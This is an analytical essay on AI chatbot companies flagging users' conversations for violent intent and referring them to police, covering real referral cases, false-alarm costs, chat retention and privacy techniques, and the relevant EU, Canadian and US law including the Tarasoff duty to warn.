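In 2026 a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo spent 54 days in custody after an OpenAI referral. He is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

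OpenAI cited the Brazilian arrest in support of its referrals, but the arrested man's lawyer denies that he is guilty. He was released because of a delay in the investigation, according to Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, so his release doesn't settle whether he is guilty. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom and all contact with his son.

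The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators couldn't tell whether a violent sentence was his own idea, an answer to a question or the next line of a story. A company can easily avoid this problem by sending both sides of the conversation.

The South Korean man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters faced milder consequences. 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that one of Claude's answers annoyed him on 24 November, and he wrote that he would blow up the headquarters and ship explosives there. Police came to his home on 2 December. He told them he had been angry and was swearing as a joke, and they closed the case on the spot. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) adds that a tactical unit went to the scene in case of an emergency.

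This was a false alarm for the purpose of preventing an attack, though the threat was real and explicit. It gave him a frightening morning. Eight days passed between the message and the visit, which suggests that someone involved didn't treat the danger as immediate.

Children may be especially likely to write such things as a joke. In autumn 2025, deputies in DeLand, Florida, arrested a 13-year-old after he asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend. *Florida student asks ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that the alert came from Gaggle, software that schools use to monitor students, not OpenAI. The Western Journal reported that the boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. The sheriff's office called it another "joke" that had created an emergency on campus.

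Arrests are a poor measure of precision. The Florida Claude user is charged under a law that, as Constantin notes, covers written or electronic threats of a mass shooting, so even a conviction wouldn't show that she meant to carry out a shooting. A company that counted every arrest as a prevented attack would overestimate how well its system works.

### What police do with too many reports

If two officers spend four hours on each of the 10,000 false referrals in the first example, the visits take 80,000 officer-hours. That is roughly a year's work for 45 officers worldwide, so the volume is manageable. The greater danger is that an officer who has followed up dozens of these reports and found nothing will pay less attention to the next one.

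Police already have this problem with the child exploitation reports they receive through the CyberTipline. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and platform staff. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, officers felt overwhelmed by the number of reports, but their main difficulty was deciding which to investigate first. An officer might have two reports that each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image, and be unable to tell from them which would lead nowhere and which would lead to a child whom the uploader was abusing.

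Part of the fault lay with the companies. Many left fields in the reporting form empty or forgot to tick the box for viral memes, which created a lot of pointless work. The reporting centre was also slow to connect reports about the same offender. Companies only had to keep the reported material for 90 days, so they had often deleted it by the time an officer asked for more.

The numbers have grown since the study, although Pfefferkorn's *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) found several key improvements within months of it. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The rise shows how quickly a new source of reports can grow, but it doesn't measure a rise in abuse, because many of the 2025 reports don't establish what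 role AI played.

OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026 covered 126,226 pieces of content, an average of about one per report, much like the pairs that officers couldn't tell apart. A referral about violence can contain more, such as dated messages from several months, which is one practical benefit of linking sessions. But the extra material helps only if someone at the company has picked out what is relevant.

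Software can recognise known abuse images far more easily than it can judge intent, yet even then many reports are wrong or involve people who meant no harm. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021, and a manual check confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases, according to EFF. A Facebook study of 150 reported accounts found that 75% had shared the images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage.

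### People in distress and minorities

A false-positive rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2% of users are in acute mental distress, and the screen wrongly flags 2% of them but only 0.06% of other users. The overall rate is about 0.1%, but the users in distress receive 40% of the false flags.

These numbers are invented, but a difference in that direction is likely. People in a crisis write about death, weapons, anger and having no way out, and they may write at length and late at night. Several warning behaviours in threat assessment, such as "last resort", resemble despair. Linking sessions could widen the difference, because someone who is unwell for months leaves many such remarks on record. It could also narrow it if earlier sessions show that the person has had the same frightening thoughts for years and never acted on them.

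The harm from a mistake is probably greater for these users too. Armed officers at the door may frighten anyone, but they pose a greater risk to someone who is suicidal or paranoid. If people expect a police visit, some who need help will stop describing their thoughts to a chatbot, or to anyone.

EFF's main concern for minorities is who receives the report. It warns that a system like Google's could report gay parents to hostile local police, or people in autocratic countries to authorities from whom they can't expect a fair hearing. Reports about chats do cross borders, as the Brazilian and South Korean cases show. A company should therefore consider both whether a threat is credible and what the police might do with the case before sending it abroad.

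Chats also contain a lot that has nothing to do with violence. EFF points out that police who search an account over a false accusation may find evidence of drug use and pursue that instead. A year of conversations with a chatbot could reveal a user's religion, immigration status or sexuality.

Classifiers may also make more mistakes about some groups, for instance by treating slang, rap lyrics or religious language as threats. AI companies could test for this by comparing false flags across dialects and languages, but none appears to have published such figures for violent intent.

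### How much worse is a missed attack?

One defence of these false alarms is that a mistaken police visit disrupts someone's afternoon, while a missed attack may kill a dozen people. This is a good argument, and putting a number on how much worse a missed attack is than a mistaken visit shows how many false alarms it can justify.

Let *L* be the number of mistaken visits that would be as bad as one missed attack. A response is worthwhile if

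*L > false alarms per real case × cost of each false alarm ÷ chance of stopping the attack*

where the cost is also measured in mistaken visits. The formula leaves out staff time and puts very different harms on one scale, which some people would reject. The costs and chances in this table are guesses.

| Response | False alarms per real case | Cost of each | Chance of stopping the attack | *L* must exceed |
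|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stricter answers after the screen** | 10,100 | 0.001 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| **Police visit after review** | 112 | 1 | 50% | about 220 |
| **Police visit without review** | 10,100 | 1 | 50% | about 20,000 |
| **Weeks in custody after review** | 112 | 100 | 50% | about 22,000 |

Most people would surely accept 220 mistaken visits to prevent one mass shooting. So the defence succeeds for visits made after a careful review, even though more than 99% of those visits go to the wrong person.

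If *L* is 10,000, the first two responses are worthwhile and the last two are not. Skipping the review looks even worse if we count only what it adds. The police would reach ten more attackers but make 990,000 more mistaken visits, so *L* would have to exceed 200,000 for this to be worthwhile. Taking someone into custody on a referral alone isn't worthwhile either, so officers need to find something else first, such as a weapon or a witness.

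The result for police visits depends heavily on the assumption that a visit stops 50% of attacks, and nobody knows the true figure. In Tumbler Ridge, a mental health assessment and a seizure of guns had not prevented the attack. If a visit stops only one attack in 100, *L* must exceed about 11,000, so visits after review no longer pass when *L* is 10,000. OpenAI could narrow down the figure by following up its referrals and publishing what the police found and what happened to the users afterwards.

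Some harms to innocent people can't be justified by any value of *L*, because they don't help to stop an attack. Google protected no child by keeping the two fathers locked out of their accounts after the police had cleared them. An AI company could restore a cleared user's account, correct the safety notes that led to the mistake, and send a correction to any other company it had warned.

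## What linking costs in privacy

False alarms harm the people whose accounts are flagged. Linking also reduces everyone else's privacy, because a company can connect a user's sessions only if it has kept them, and it can't know in advance whose sessions it will need.

### What a company keeps, and for how long

A company has to keep the chats of the man with the rifle, or notes on them, for almost three months to connect his sessions in March, April and May. If it bans him, it also has to keep his phone number, device details or other identifiers to recognise him later. If it then finds a second account, it stores the link between the two accounts.

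The companies' rules are clearest for ordinary chats. The entries for Anthropic and Google (for its Gemini chatbot) follow their consumer policies of 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saved chats** | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
| **Deleted chats** | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to three years if a person has reviewed them |
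| **Temporary chats** | Up to 30 days | About 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
| **Flagged chats or banned accounts** | No fixed limit | Up to two years for the chats, seven for safety scores | Up to three years for chats that a person has reviewed |

The exceptions matter most for linking because they let a company keep flagged chats that the user has deleted. Deleting a chat also does not delete files that the user saved separately, such as an uploaded photo, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

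OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives no specific retention period for data from banned accounts, but lists what the company considers when it sets one, including how sensitive the data is. OpenAI normally removes a phone number 30 days after someone deletes an account. It doesn't promise to do this if it disabled the account for a violation, which would make sense if it uses old numbers to recognise people who return.

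Keeping banned users' identifiers indefinitely is hard to justify for every kind of ban. Half of the returning users in the Wikipedia study came back within about five days, though some took far longer. A company could keep a spammer's identifiers for a few months and those of someone banned over a planned shooting for several years.

Under its 2025 rule, Anthropic could keep a safety score for five years after deleting the conversation behind it. Without the conversation, nobody could check whether an apparent threat was a line from a novel.

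The rules are vaguest for the records that linking creates. OpenAI calls its safety summaries temporary but has not published how long they last, or whether deleting a chat also deletes a summary based on it. None of the three companies appears to publish how long it keeps a link between accounts. If a company wrongly links a teenager's account to his banned brother's, the error could for years affect how reviewers see him.

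### A record on everyone

In its European policy, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent misuse. In the invented example with a billion users and 100 attackers, monitoring all content would mean processing the chats of about 10 million harmless people for each attacker.

Companies can reply that software does nearly all of this and that no employee ever sees most conversations. That is a fair answer to people who worry about employees reading their conversations, but a weaker one to people who worry about being recorded, because a linked record reveals more than its parts. The man's three sessions are about a lost job, an office building and gun law. Together they describe a grudge, the place where its target works and an interest in weapons. A thief or a hostile lawyer could use that record even if the man is harmless.

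The record also covers people who never agreed to be in it. The manager may never have used a chatbot, but the company now stores his name, his workplace and a former employee's opinion of him.

A company can keep long-term notes only on users who have already said something alarming, as OpenAI roughly does with its safety summaries, so that most people have no note at all. But to remember faint signs, it has to keep notes on people who have shown nothing more than that.

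Keeping a user's history sometimes helps the user. Months of chapter drafts can show that a question about a murder is for a book, and the Houston father cleared himself with old messages to a paediatrician. Users also have an interest in being protected, both from violence and from something terrible they might do themselves in a crisis. These are good reasons to keep some history, but the company doesn't have to keep it in a form that any reviewer can open.

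### Notes on a person's state of mind

A safety summary might record that a user is suicidal, paranoid or obsessed with an ex-partner. This is among the most sensitive information a company can hold about someone. If it is wrong, the user will probably never find out, because the summary is not part of the chat history he can see.

Such notes can be used for blackmail. In 2020, a man who had obtained the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, threatened to publish patients' therapy notes unless they paid him. Vastaamo's patients at least knew a therapist was taking notes, whereas a chatbot user may think of the conversation as a diary, as the woman in the Florida case reportedly did.

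The obvious way to protect privacy is to record less. A note such as "User named a target and said he owns a rifle" contains most of the information needed in a later session, without guessing at a diagnosis. It would leave out some useful context, such as a worsening delusion, but a reviewer could still find that in the original conversation.

### Who else can get the records

Governments already ask AI companies for chats, and a company can hand over only the data it has. For people outside the United States, the request may come from a foreign government. In *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026), Michael Harvey, British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner, notes that under the US Cloud Act even data on servers in Canada can be subject to American legal process if an American company holds it.

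Private lawsuits can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI may keep deleted chats for certain legal reasons, and the order counted as one. It applied to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

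The Tumbler Ridge ruling shows how little protection a user may have once she can't object. Judge Corley dismissed OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law as vague. She observed that "no British Columbia entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest" in the logs, according to The Canadian Press. The public has an unusually strong interest in this case, but the next set of logs might belong to someone a company wrongly suspected.

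Leaks are the other danger. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm it used, that exposed the names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details of some of OpenAI's business users. These are the kinds of details a company compares to link accounts, though the breach did not expose chats.

Restricted access reduces the risk from a company's own staff. According to OpenAI's guide to consumer data, only authorised people who need to see a chat may open it, and the company logs every access. Neither measure protects chats from a court order, but short retention limits what the company can hand over, because it will have deleted some chats before the order arrives.

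### Do people stop seeking help?

In its guide to consumer data, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". Anyone who followed that advice strictly would never tell ChatGPT about a violent thought, and OpenAI would lose a possible warning sign.

Surveys show that people hold back information in general. Harvey cites one commissioned by Canada's federal privacy commissioner, in which three-quarters of respondents were less willing to share personal information with organisations than five years earlier. It found that 78% had refused to provide information and 52% had deleted an account over privacy concerns. The questions were not about chatbots, and people who refuse to give a shop their email address may still confide in ChatGPT.

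Behaviour is better evidence of how surveillance affects people than opinion is. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views fell by about a fifth. Reading an encyclopedia is legal and nearly anonymous, so the drop suggests that fear of surveillance can deter harmless people. However, news events may explain part of the drop, and looking up a terrorist group is very different from admitting that one wants to hurt somebody.

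No published experiment appears to test whether people tell a chatbot less about violent or suicidal thoughts when they know about safety reviews and police referrals. A company could run one by plainly explaining its rules to randomly chosen users and comparing what they later disclose with what other users disclose. It would need to include only people who are not in crisis, or use a hypothetical situation, because scaring someone out of asking for help would be a serious harm.

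As a rough calculation, suppose 20 million of a billion users are in acute distress, and news of police referrals makes 1% of them, or 200,000, stop confiding in a chatbot. In the invented example from the previous section, police visits after review would stop about 45 attacks, saving 450 lives if each attack would have killed ten people. If about one in 440 of the people who stopped confiding died as a result, the deaths would equal the lives saved.

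That may be too pessimistic, since some people deterred from confiding in a chatbot would talk to a friend or a doctor instead, and a chatbot can make a crisis worse. But a small change among very many people can outweigh a large benefit in a few cases. This supports OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police. It also supports explaining the rules clearly, since people who have heard only that "ChatGPT reports you" may think the threshold for reporting is much lower than it is.

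### Technical ways to expose less

#### Reporting only on groups

Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across many users, leaves out clusters with too few users or conversations. If the minimum were 100 users, an analyst could learn that thousands of people describe grievances against a boss but couldn't see the one man who also named a building. The threshold therefore hides a lone attacker as well as protecting ordinary users. For safety work, Anthropic lets authorised staff trace a cluster back to accounts, which removes some of that protection.

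#### Hashing identifiers

A company can store a hash of a banned user's phone number and compare it with the hashes of new numbers. This does little to protect privacy if anyone can compute the hash. A modern graphics card can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers within seconds, so a thief could recover every number on a stolen list.

Mixing in a secret key, stored on a separate system, prevents this as long as the thief doesn't get the key too. The company can then match only exact values, because changing a single digit produces a completely different hash. That is acceptable for phone numbers but not for a device fingerprint that changes with each browser update. Hashing each part of the fingerprint separately would help, but values with few possibilities, such as a time zone, would be easy to guess if the key leaked.

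#### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two companies find the identifiers that appear on both their lists while hiding the rest. One version works as follows:

1. Each company chooses a secret number, *a* for one and *b* for the other.
2. The first company turns each identifier *x* into a number *H(x)*, raises it to the power *a* using a kind of arithmetic that is very hard to reverse, and sends the result to the second.
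3. The second company raises what it receives to the power *b*. It also sends its own identifiers, already raised to *b*, to the first company, which raises them to *a*.
4. The companies compare the results. An identifier on both lists gives the same value either way, because *H(x)ᵃᵇ = H(x)ᵇᵃ*.

An AI company could use this method to check its users against another company's list of people banned for threats, without receiving the whole list. But every match still reveals something damaging about a person, and the method can't detect mistaken bans. A dishonest company could also fill its own list with guesses to find out who is on the other company's list. A match also comes without the chat, so reviewers lack context.

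#### Processing on the user's device

In 2021, Apple announced a system that would compare photos being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud storage with known child abuse images. The system combined private set intersection with a threshold, so that Apple could decrypt information about the matching photos only after about 30 matches. Critics feared that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

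A threshold is attractive for linking sessions because a device could encrypt each signal so that the company could read none of them until there were, say, five. But a simple count gives a complaint about a boss the same weight as a detailed plan to kill him, and the first explicit plan might stay unreadable until four more signals arrived.

On-device checks also protect privacy less when the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because the company receives every message anyway. If the history exists only on a phone, it disappears when the user switches phones.

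Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated checks for business customers, applies a related idea. The content stays on the customer's systems or is stored on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with the customer's keys. Human reviewers cannot see a conversation unless the customer shares it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system does not cover consumer versions of ChatGPT, so it does little for the privacy of anyone on an ordinary plan, including a lone attacker.

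#### Hiding identities from reviewers

A company could replace names and addresses with codes before a reviewer reads a case. The reviewer would see that the user blames PERSON-1, who works at PLACE-1, and later asks about the staff entrance at PLACE-1. A separate team would attach real identities only if the reviewer escalated the case.

This method keeps the connection that matters. Its main drawback is that it takes time, which is scarce when someone says he is already driving to a target. It also doesn't make the user anonymous, because a job, a town and an unusual hobby can together identify someone. It is still probably the best compromise for violent intent, because it is the only one of these methods that leaves a human reviewer nearly all the evidence.

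### What data-protection law asks for

#### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it for incompatible ones, a rule called *purpose limitation*. Under *data minimisation*, the company must also limit the data to what it needs for those purposes. A separate rule bars the company from storing the data for longer than those purposes require.

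If a company looking for signs of violent intent notes that someone is desperate, purpose limitation would stop it from using that note to choose which ads he sees. This is a practical concern because ChatGPT can use past chats to personalise ads for users who consent. Minimisation would favour keeping a short note over a full transcript when the note is enough. A company that keeps everything because any remark might matter later would struggle to satisfy either rule.

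Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. OpenAI mostly relies on "legitimate interests" for detecting misuse when no law requires it to act. This basis requires the company to weigh its own interests, or someone else's, against the user's rights. Users can object, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds, which would surely include stopping a shooting. The case for keeping a harmless person's angry messages for years is much weaker.

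The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. To process it, the company needs a further ground besides legitimate interests, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data counts as sensitive if someone can infer such a fact from it. A note that a user seems paranoid would therefore probably qualify, even if he never mentioned a diagnosis. OpenAI's European policy does not name a separate ground for such notes.

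The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This rule would clearly cover an automatic report to the police. It probably would not cover a one-day pause of a chatbot account, but it might cover a permanent ban that made someone lose years of work. OpenAI's human reviewers keep its referrals outside the rule only if they make the decision themselves. In 2023, the same court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. By that reasoning, human review may not keep a referral outside the rule if the reviewer approves nearly every high risk score.

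Users have a right to see their data and correct errors. This right is nearly useless for safety notes unless users know the notes exist. A company has some reason not to show a dangerous person exactly what it noticed, but it could reveal older notes once a case is closed.

#### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), has similar rules on purposes, collection and retention. It also requires that the purpose be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate. To apply that test, Canadian courts and regulators ask how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need, whether the method works, whether a less invasive one would do, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate.

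Under this test, there is a strong case that linking is needed but little proof that it works. Nobody has published how many violent users it finds that single-session checks would miss. A company would have to measure that to defend its system.

PIPEDA treats health information as almost always sensitive and other information as sensitive depending on context, so months of confessions to a chatbot would very likely count as sensitive. It has no general rule on automated decisions like the GDPR's, but Quebec's law gives people the right to learn of a fully automated decision and to put their case to a member of staff. PIPEDA also requires a company that used information to decide something about a person to keep it long enough for that person to see it. A banned user could need the flagged chat for an appeal.

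Canadian law relies more on consent than the GDPR does. Harvey supports the principle of consent but compares giving it today to sitting in a jetliner's cockpit with a thick manual and controls that may not be connected to anything. A user who accepts ChatGPT's terms probably doesn't imagine a reviewer reading his March and May sessions together.

### The investigation in British Columbia

A British Columbia law replaces most of PIPEDA for data that businesses handle within the province. Harvey's office enforces the provincial law and is investigating OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge.

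After news reports connected ChatGPT to the shooting, the office asked OpenAI for information about its policies, its practices and its products' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. On 27 October, the office announced that OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order.

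The investigation is about how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies and whether that use is appropriate, more than whether OpenAI should have called the police. It also considers whether the replies may influence behaviour. The investigation bears directly on safety summaries, which use what a person said earlier to change what ChatGPT tells them later. Using a summary to help calm someone down is also an attempt to influence behaviour with sensitive information, though most people would approve of the purpose.

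The public reports don't give OpenAI's legal arguments, so it's unclear whether the company is repeating one it made in an earlier case. It argued then that the provincial and federal commissioners couldn't both have jurisdiction over the same matter. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records that the provincial office rejected this argument, partly because a federal order exempts data handling within British Columbia from the federal rules.

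In that earlier case, which ended in May 2026, four Canadian privacy offices examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that OpenAI had initially collected too much personal information from websites and licensed datasets to train them. They did not rule on how the company watches its users for signs of violence.

OpenAI has also refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history, the province's attorney general said in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In California, the company cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the same chats sealed, but it is also fighting the office that enforces that law. The two positions can be consistent, since a company may believe both that a user deserves privacy and that a regulator has asked for too much. But if OpenAI wins in British Columbia, outsiders will find it harder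 to check what the company does with the records it keeps for safety.

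## What the law permits and requires

Data-protection law limits what a company may keep about its users. Other rules determine whether it may or must share that information with the police. In the United States and Canada, an AI company generally may report a user who seems to be planning an attack, but it has no clear duty to do so. The European Union requires some online services to make such reports, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers private conversations with a chatbot.

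### Permission to tell the police

#### The United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. Under the emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the US Code, a company may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Another provision applies a similar test to account data such as names.

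The exception requires the company to sincerely believe that someone is in danger, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Before Congress loosened the test in 2002, the danger had to be "immediate" and the company's belief had to be reasonable. The disclosure must still be urgent. The exception easily covers a man who writes that he is driving to his ex-wife's house with a rifle, but it is harder to apply to a student who plans to attack a graduation ceremony in ten months.

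The exception also covers only disclosures to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. Read literally, it would let OpenAI send a Canadian user's messages to the FBI but not directly to the RCMP. That may be why the reports about the Brazilian farmer and the South Korean man both went through the FBI. The Act does let a company give account data to foreign police.

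These limits apply only if the Act covers chatbots. It may not, because Congress wrote it for email and rented computer storage. A ChatGPT user's messages go to OpenAI's own system. If OpenAI counts as the recipient, it can consent to the disclosure itself, as the recipient of an email can. The Act also protects stored data only if the company has no right to look at the data for other purposes, but OpenAI checks chats for safety and trains on them by default.

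OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that OpenAI cannot consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She did not rule that ChatGPT falls outside the Act. If a later court rules that it does, AI companies won't need an emergency to call the police, but users will also lose a federal safeguard against disclosures unrelated to safety.

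#### Canada

Under PIPEDA, a company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It must then tell the user about the disclosure in writing without delay. If the user is planning violence, this notice could warn them that the police are coming.

A separate provision of PIPEDA lets a company give the police information on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. PIPEDA therefore didn't prevent OpenAI from reporting to the police in June 2025 if OpenAI had such grounds.

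#### The European Union

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data to protect someone's "vital interests", which include their life. That provision fits a report about one urgent threat much better than it fits routine monitoring. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that a social network can't use vital interests to justify processing data in a purely abstract and preventive way.

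The same judgment weakens "legitimate interests", the other obvious legal basis for a voluntary report. The court held that a private company generally can't treat sharing data with the police as a legitimate interest of its own, because that aim is unrelated to its business. OpenAI's reliance on this basis therefore makes sense when it enforces its own rules but is harder to justify when it sends a user's chats to the police.

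A legal duty to report removes much of this difficulty, because complying with the law is a separate legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR. A company may therefore face less legal risk in Europe when it is required to report a threat than when it does so voluntarily.

### Europe's duty to report

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned if it becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The service must also hand over all relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. If the service can't tell which country is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

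This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because suspicion is enough and the crime doesn't have to be imminent. The student with the graduation plan would probably meet it. If a user in France had described mass killings for several days and experienced investigators had wanted to call the police, a hosting company would have trouble arguing that it suspected nothing.

The duty to report applies only once the company is aware of the information, and the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor users or search for illegal activity. It is unsettled whether an automated flag counts as awareness. If it did, the company in the earlier example, whose screen flags a million harmless users, might have to report all of them. Requiring a human reviewer's suspicion makes more sense. On that reading, a company may have to report if it links the March grievance with the April question about the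 staff entrance, but has nothing to report if it never connects them.

#### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT fits this definition because it stores prompts, uploaded files and past conversations so that users can return to them. The counterargument is that people use a chatbot to get answers, not storage, and that the company's model writes half of each conversation. But Article 18 covers *any* information the company becomes aware of, and signs of intent usually appear in what the user writes.

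A custom chatbot that one user builds and others can find is a clearer case because OpenAI stores and publishes the builder's material, while a temporary chat is a weaker case.

OpenAI's own reporting suggests that ChatGPT is a hosting service. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and describes how the company handles notices of illegal content under Article 16, which binds only hosting services. But the report also covers public products such as a developer forum, so it doesn't amount to an admission that every private chat counts as hosting. The report doesn't mention Article 18, and the DSA doesn't require transparency reports to count Article 18 reports, so outsiders can't tell how often any AI company makes them.

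Germany also has an older duty that isn't limited to hosting services. Under section 138 of its criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while there is still time to prevent it must tell the authorities or the intended victim. Anyone who stays silent faces up to five years in prison. The section binds people, not companies, so it could apply to a reviewer in Berlin who reads a believable plan and tells no one.

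### What American law requires

In the United States, section 2258A of title 18 of the federal code requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so risks a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. Since 2024, companies must also keep the material they report for a year instead of 90 days.

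US federal law does not generally require online companies to report threats of violence. In 2015, senators proposed requiring them to report terrorist activity, but critics objected that the term was too vague, and Congress never passed the measure. Much violent language is protected speech, unlike child sexual abuse images, which are illegal in themselves.

The duty to report abuse material applies to the same two kinds of provider as the Stored Communications Act. If courts decide that ChatGPT is neither kind, OpenAI's duty to report will also be in doubt, although the company could keep reporting it voluntarily.

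### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

Without a statute, the victims' best hope is a duty created by judges. The best-known example comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969, a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from a trip. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her that October.

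Her parents sued because nobody had warned her or them. American law ordinarily doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with the patient. When a therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning her or calling the police. The court held that confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to others.

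The psychologist in the Tarasoff case had told the police, but Tarasoff was still killed. A duty that a company could meet by sending a report would not have helped her.

#### Relationship and control

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn". The company doesn't choose its users, examine them or agree to treat them, and its only real control over them is closing their accounts. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant has no duty to protect someone from harm caused by a third person, even if the harm is foreseeable, unless the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

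Plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI's relationship with its users is closer than it first appears. Many people tell a chatbot things they would tell a therapist, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm users in crisis and to carry safety notes from one session to the next. Courts can also recognize new special relationships. In 2018, the same court held that universities have one with their students during classroom activities, partly because students depend on them for a safe environment. But users don't depend on OpenAI for their physical safety in that way, and the victims at Tumbler Ridge had no relationship with the company.

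#### An identifiable victim

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a teenager in custody said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without issuing a warning, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn because the threat was to a large, undefined group. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs face a similar difficulty if, as Follman reported, the June messages were about a shopping mall, not the school.

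Linking sessions can make a victim identifiable. None of the hypothetical user's sessions contains a threat against his manager, but together they point to one man and one building. The *Tarasoff* court wrote that a therapist may not have to investigate who the victim is, though sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal it. It is unclear whether using software to compare three months of chats in a second would count as an investigation or as a moment's reflection.

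#### Professional judgement

Courts measure a therapist's decision against what other competent therapists would have done. The reviewers who read flagged chats have no shared licence or published standard, and usually no chance to question the user. A court could judge them by the standards of threat assessment, but instruments such as TRAP-18 are designed for a trained assessor with a full case file. The psychiatrists who opposed the *Tarasoff* ruling argued that even therapists can't reliably predict violence, and that argument applies more strongly to reviewers who have only text.

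#### Scale

A therapist may have a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT has around a billion users. A company that can be sued for every missed attacker, but rarely for an unnecessary report, has good reason to report far more people. To protect itself legally, it would then report the 10,000 harmless people left after review in the earlier example, and police would visit them.

Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states before and after they introduced laws on therapists' duty to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate seems too large to take at face value, because only a small share of killers are in therapy shortly before the crime, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

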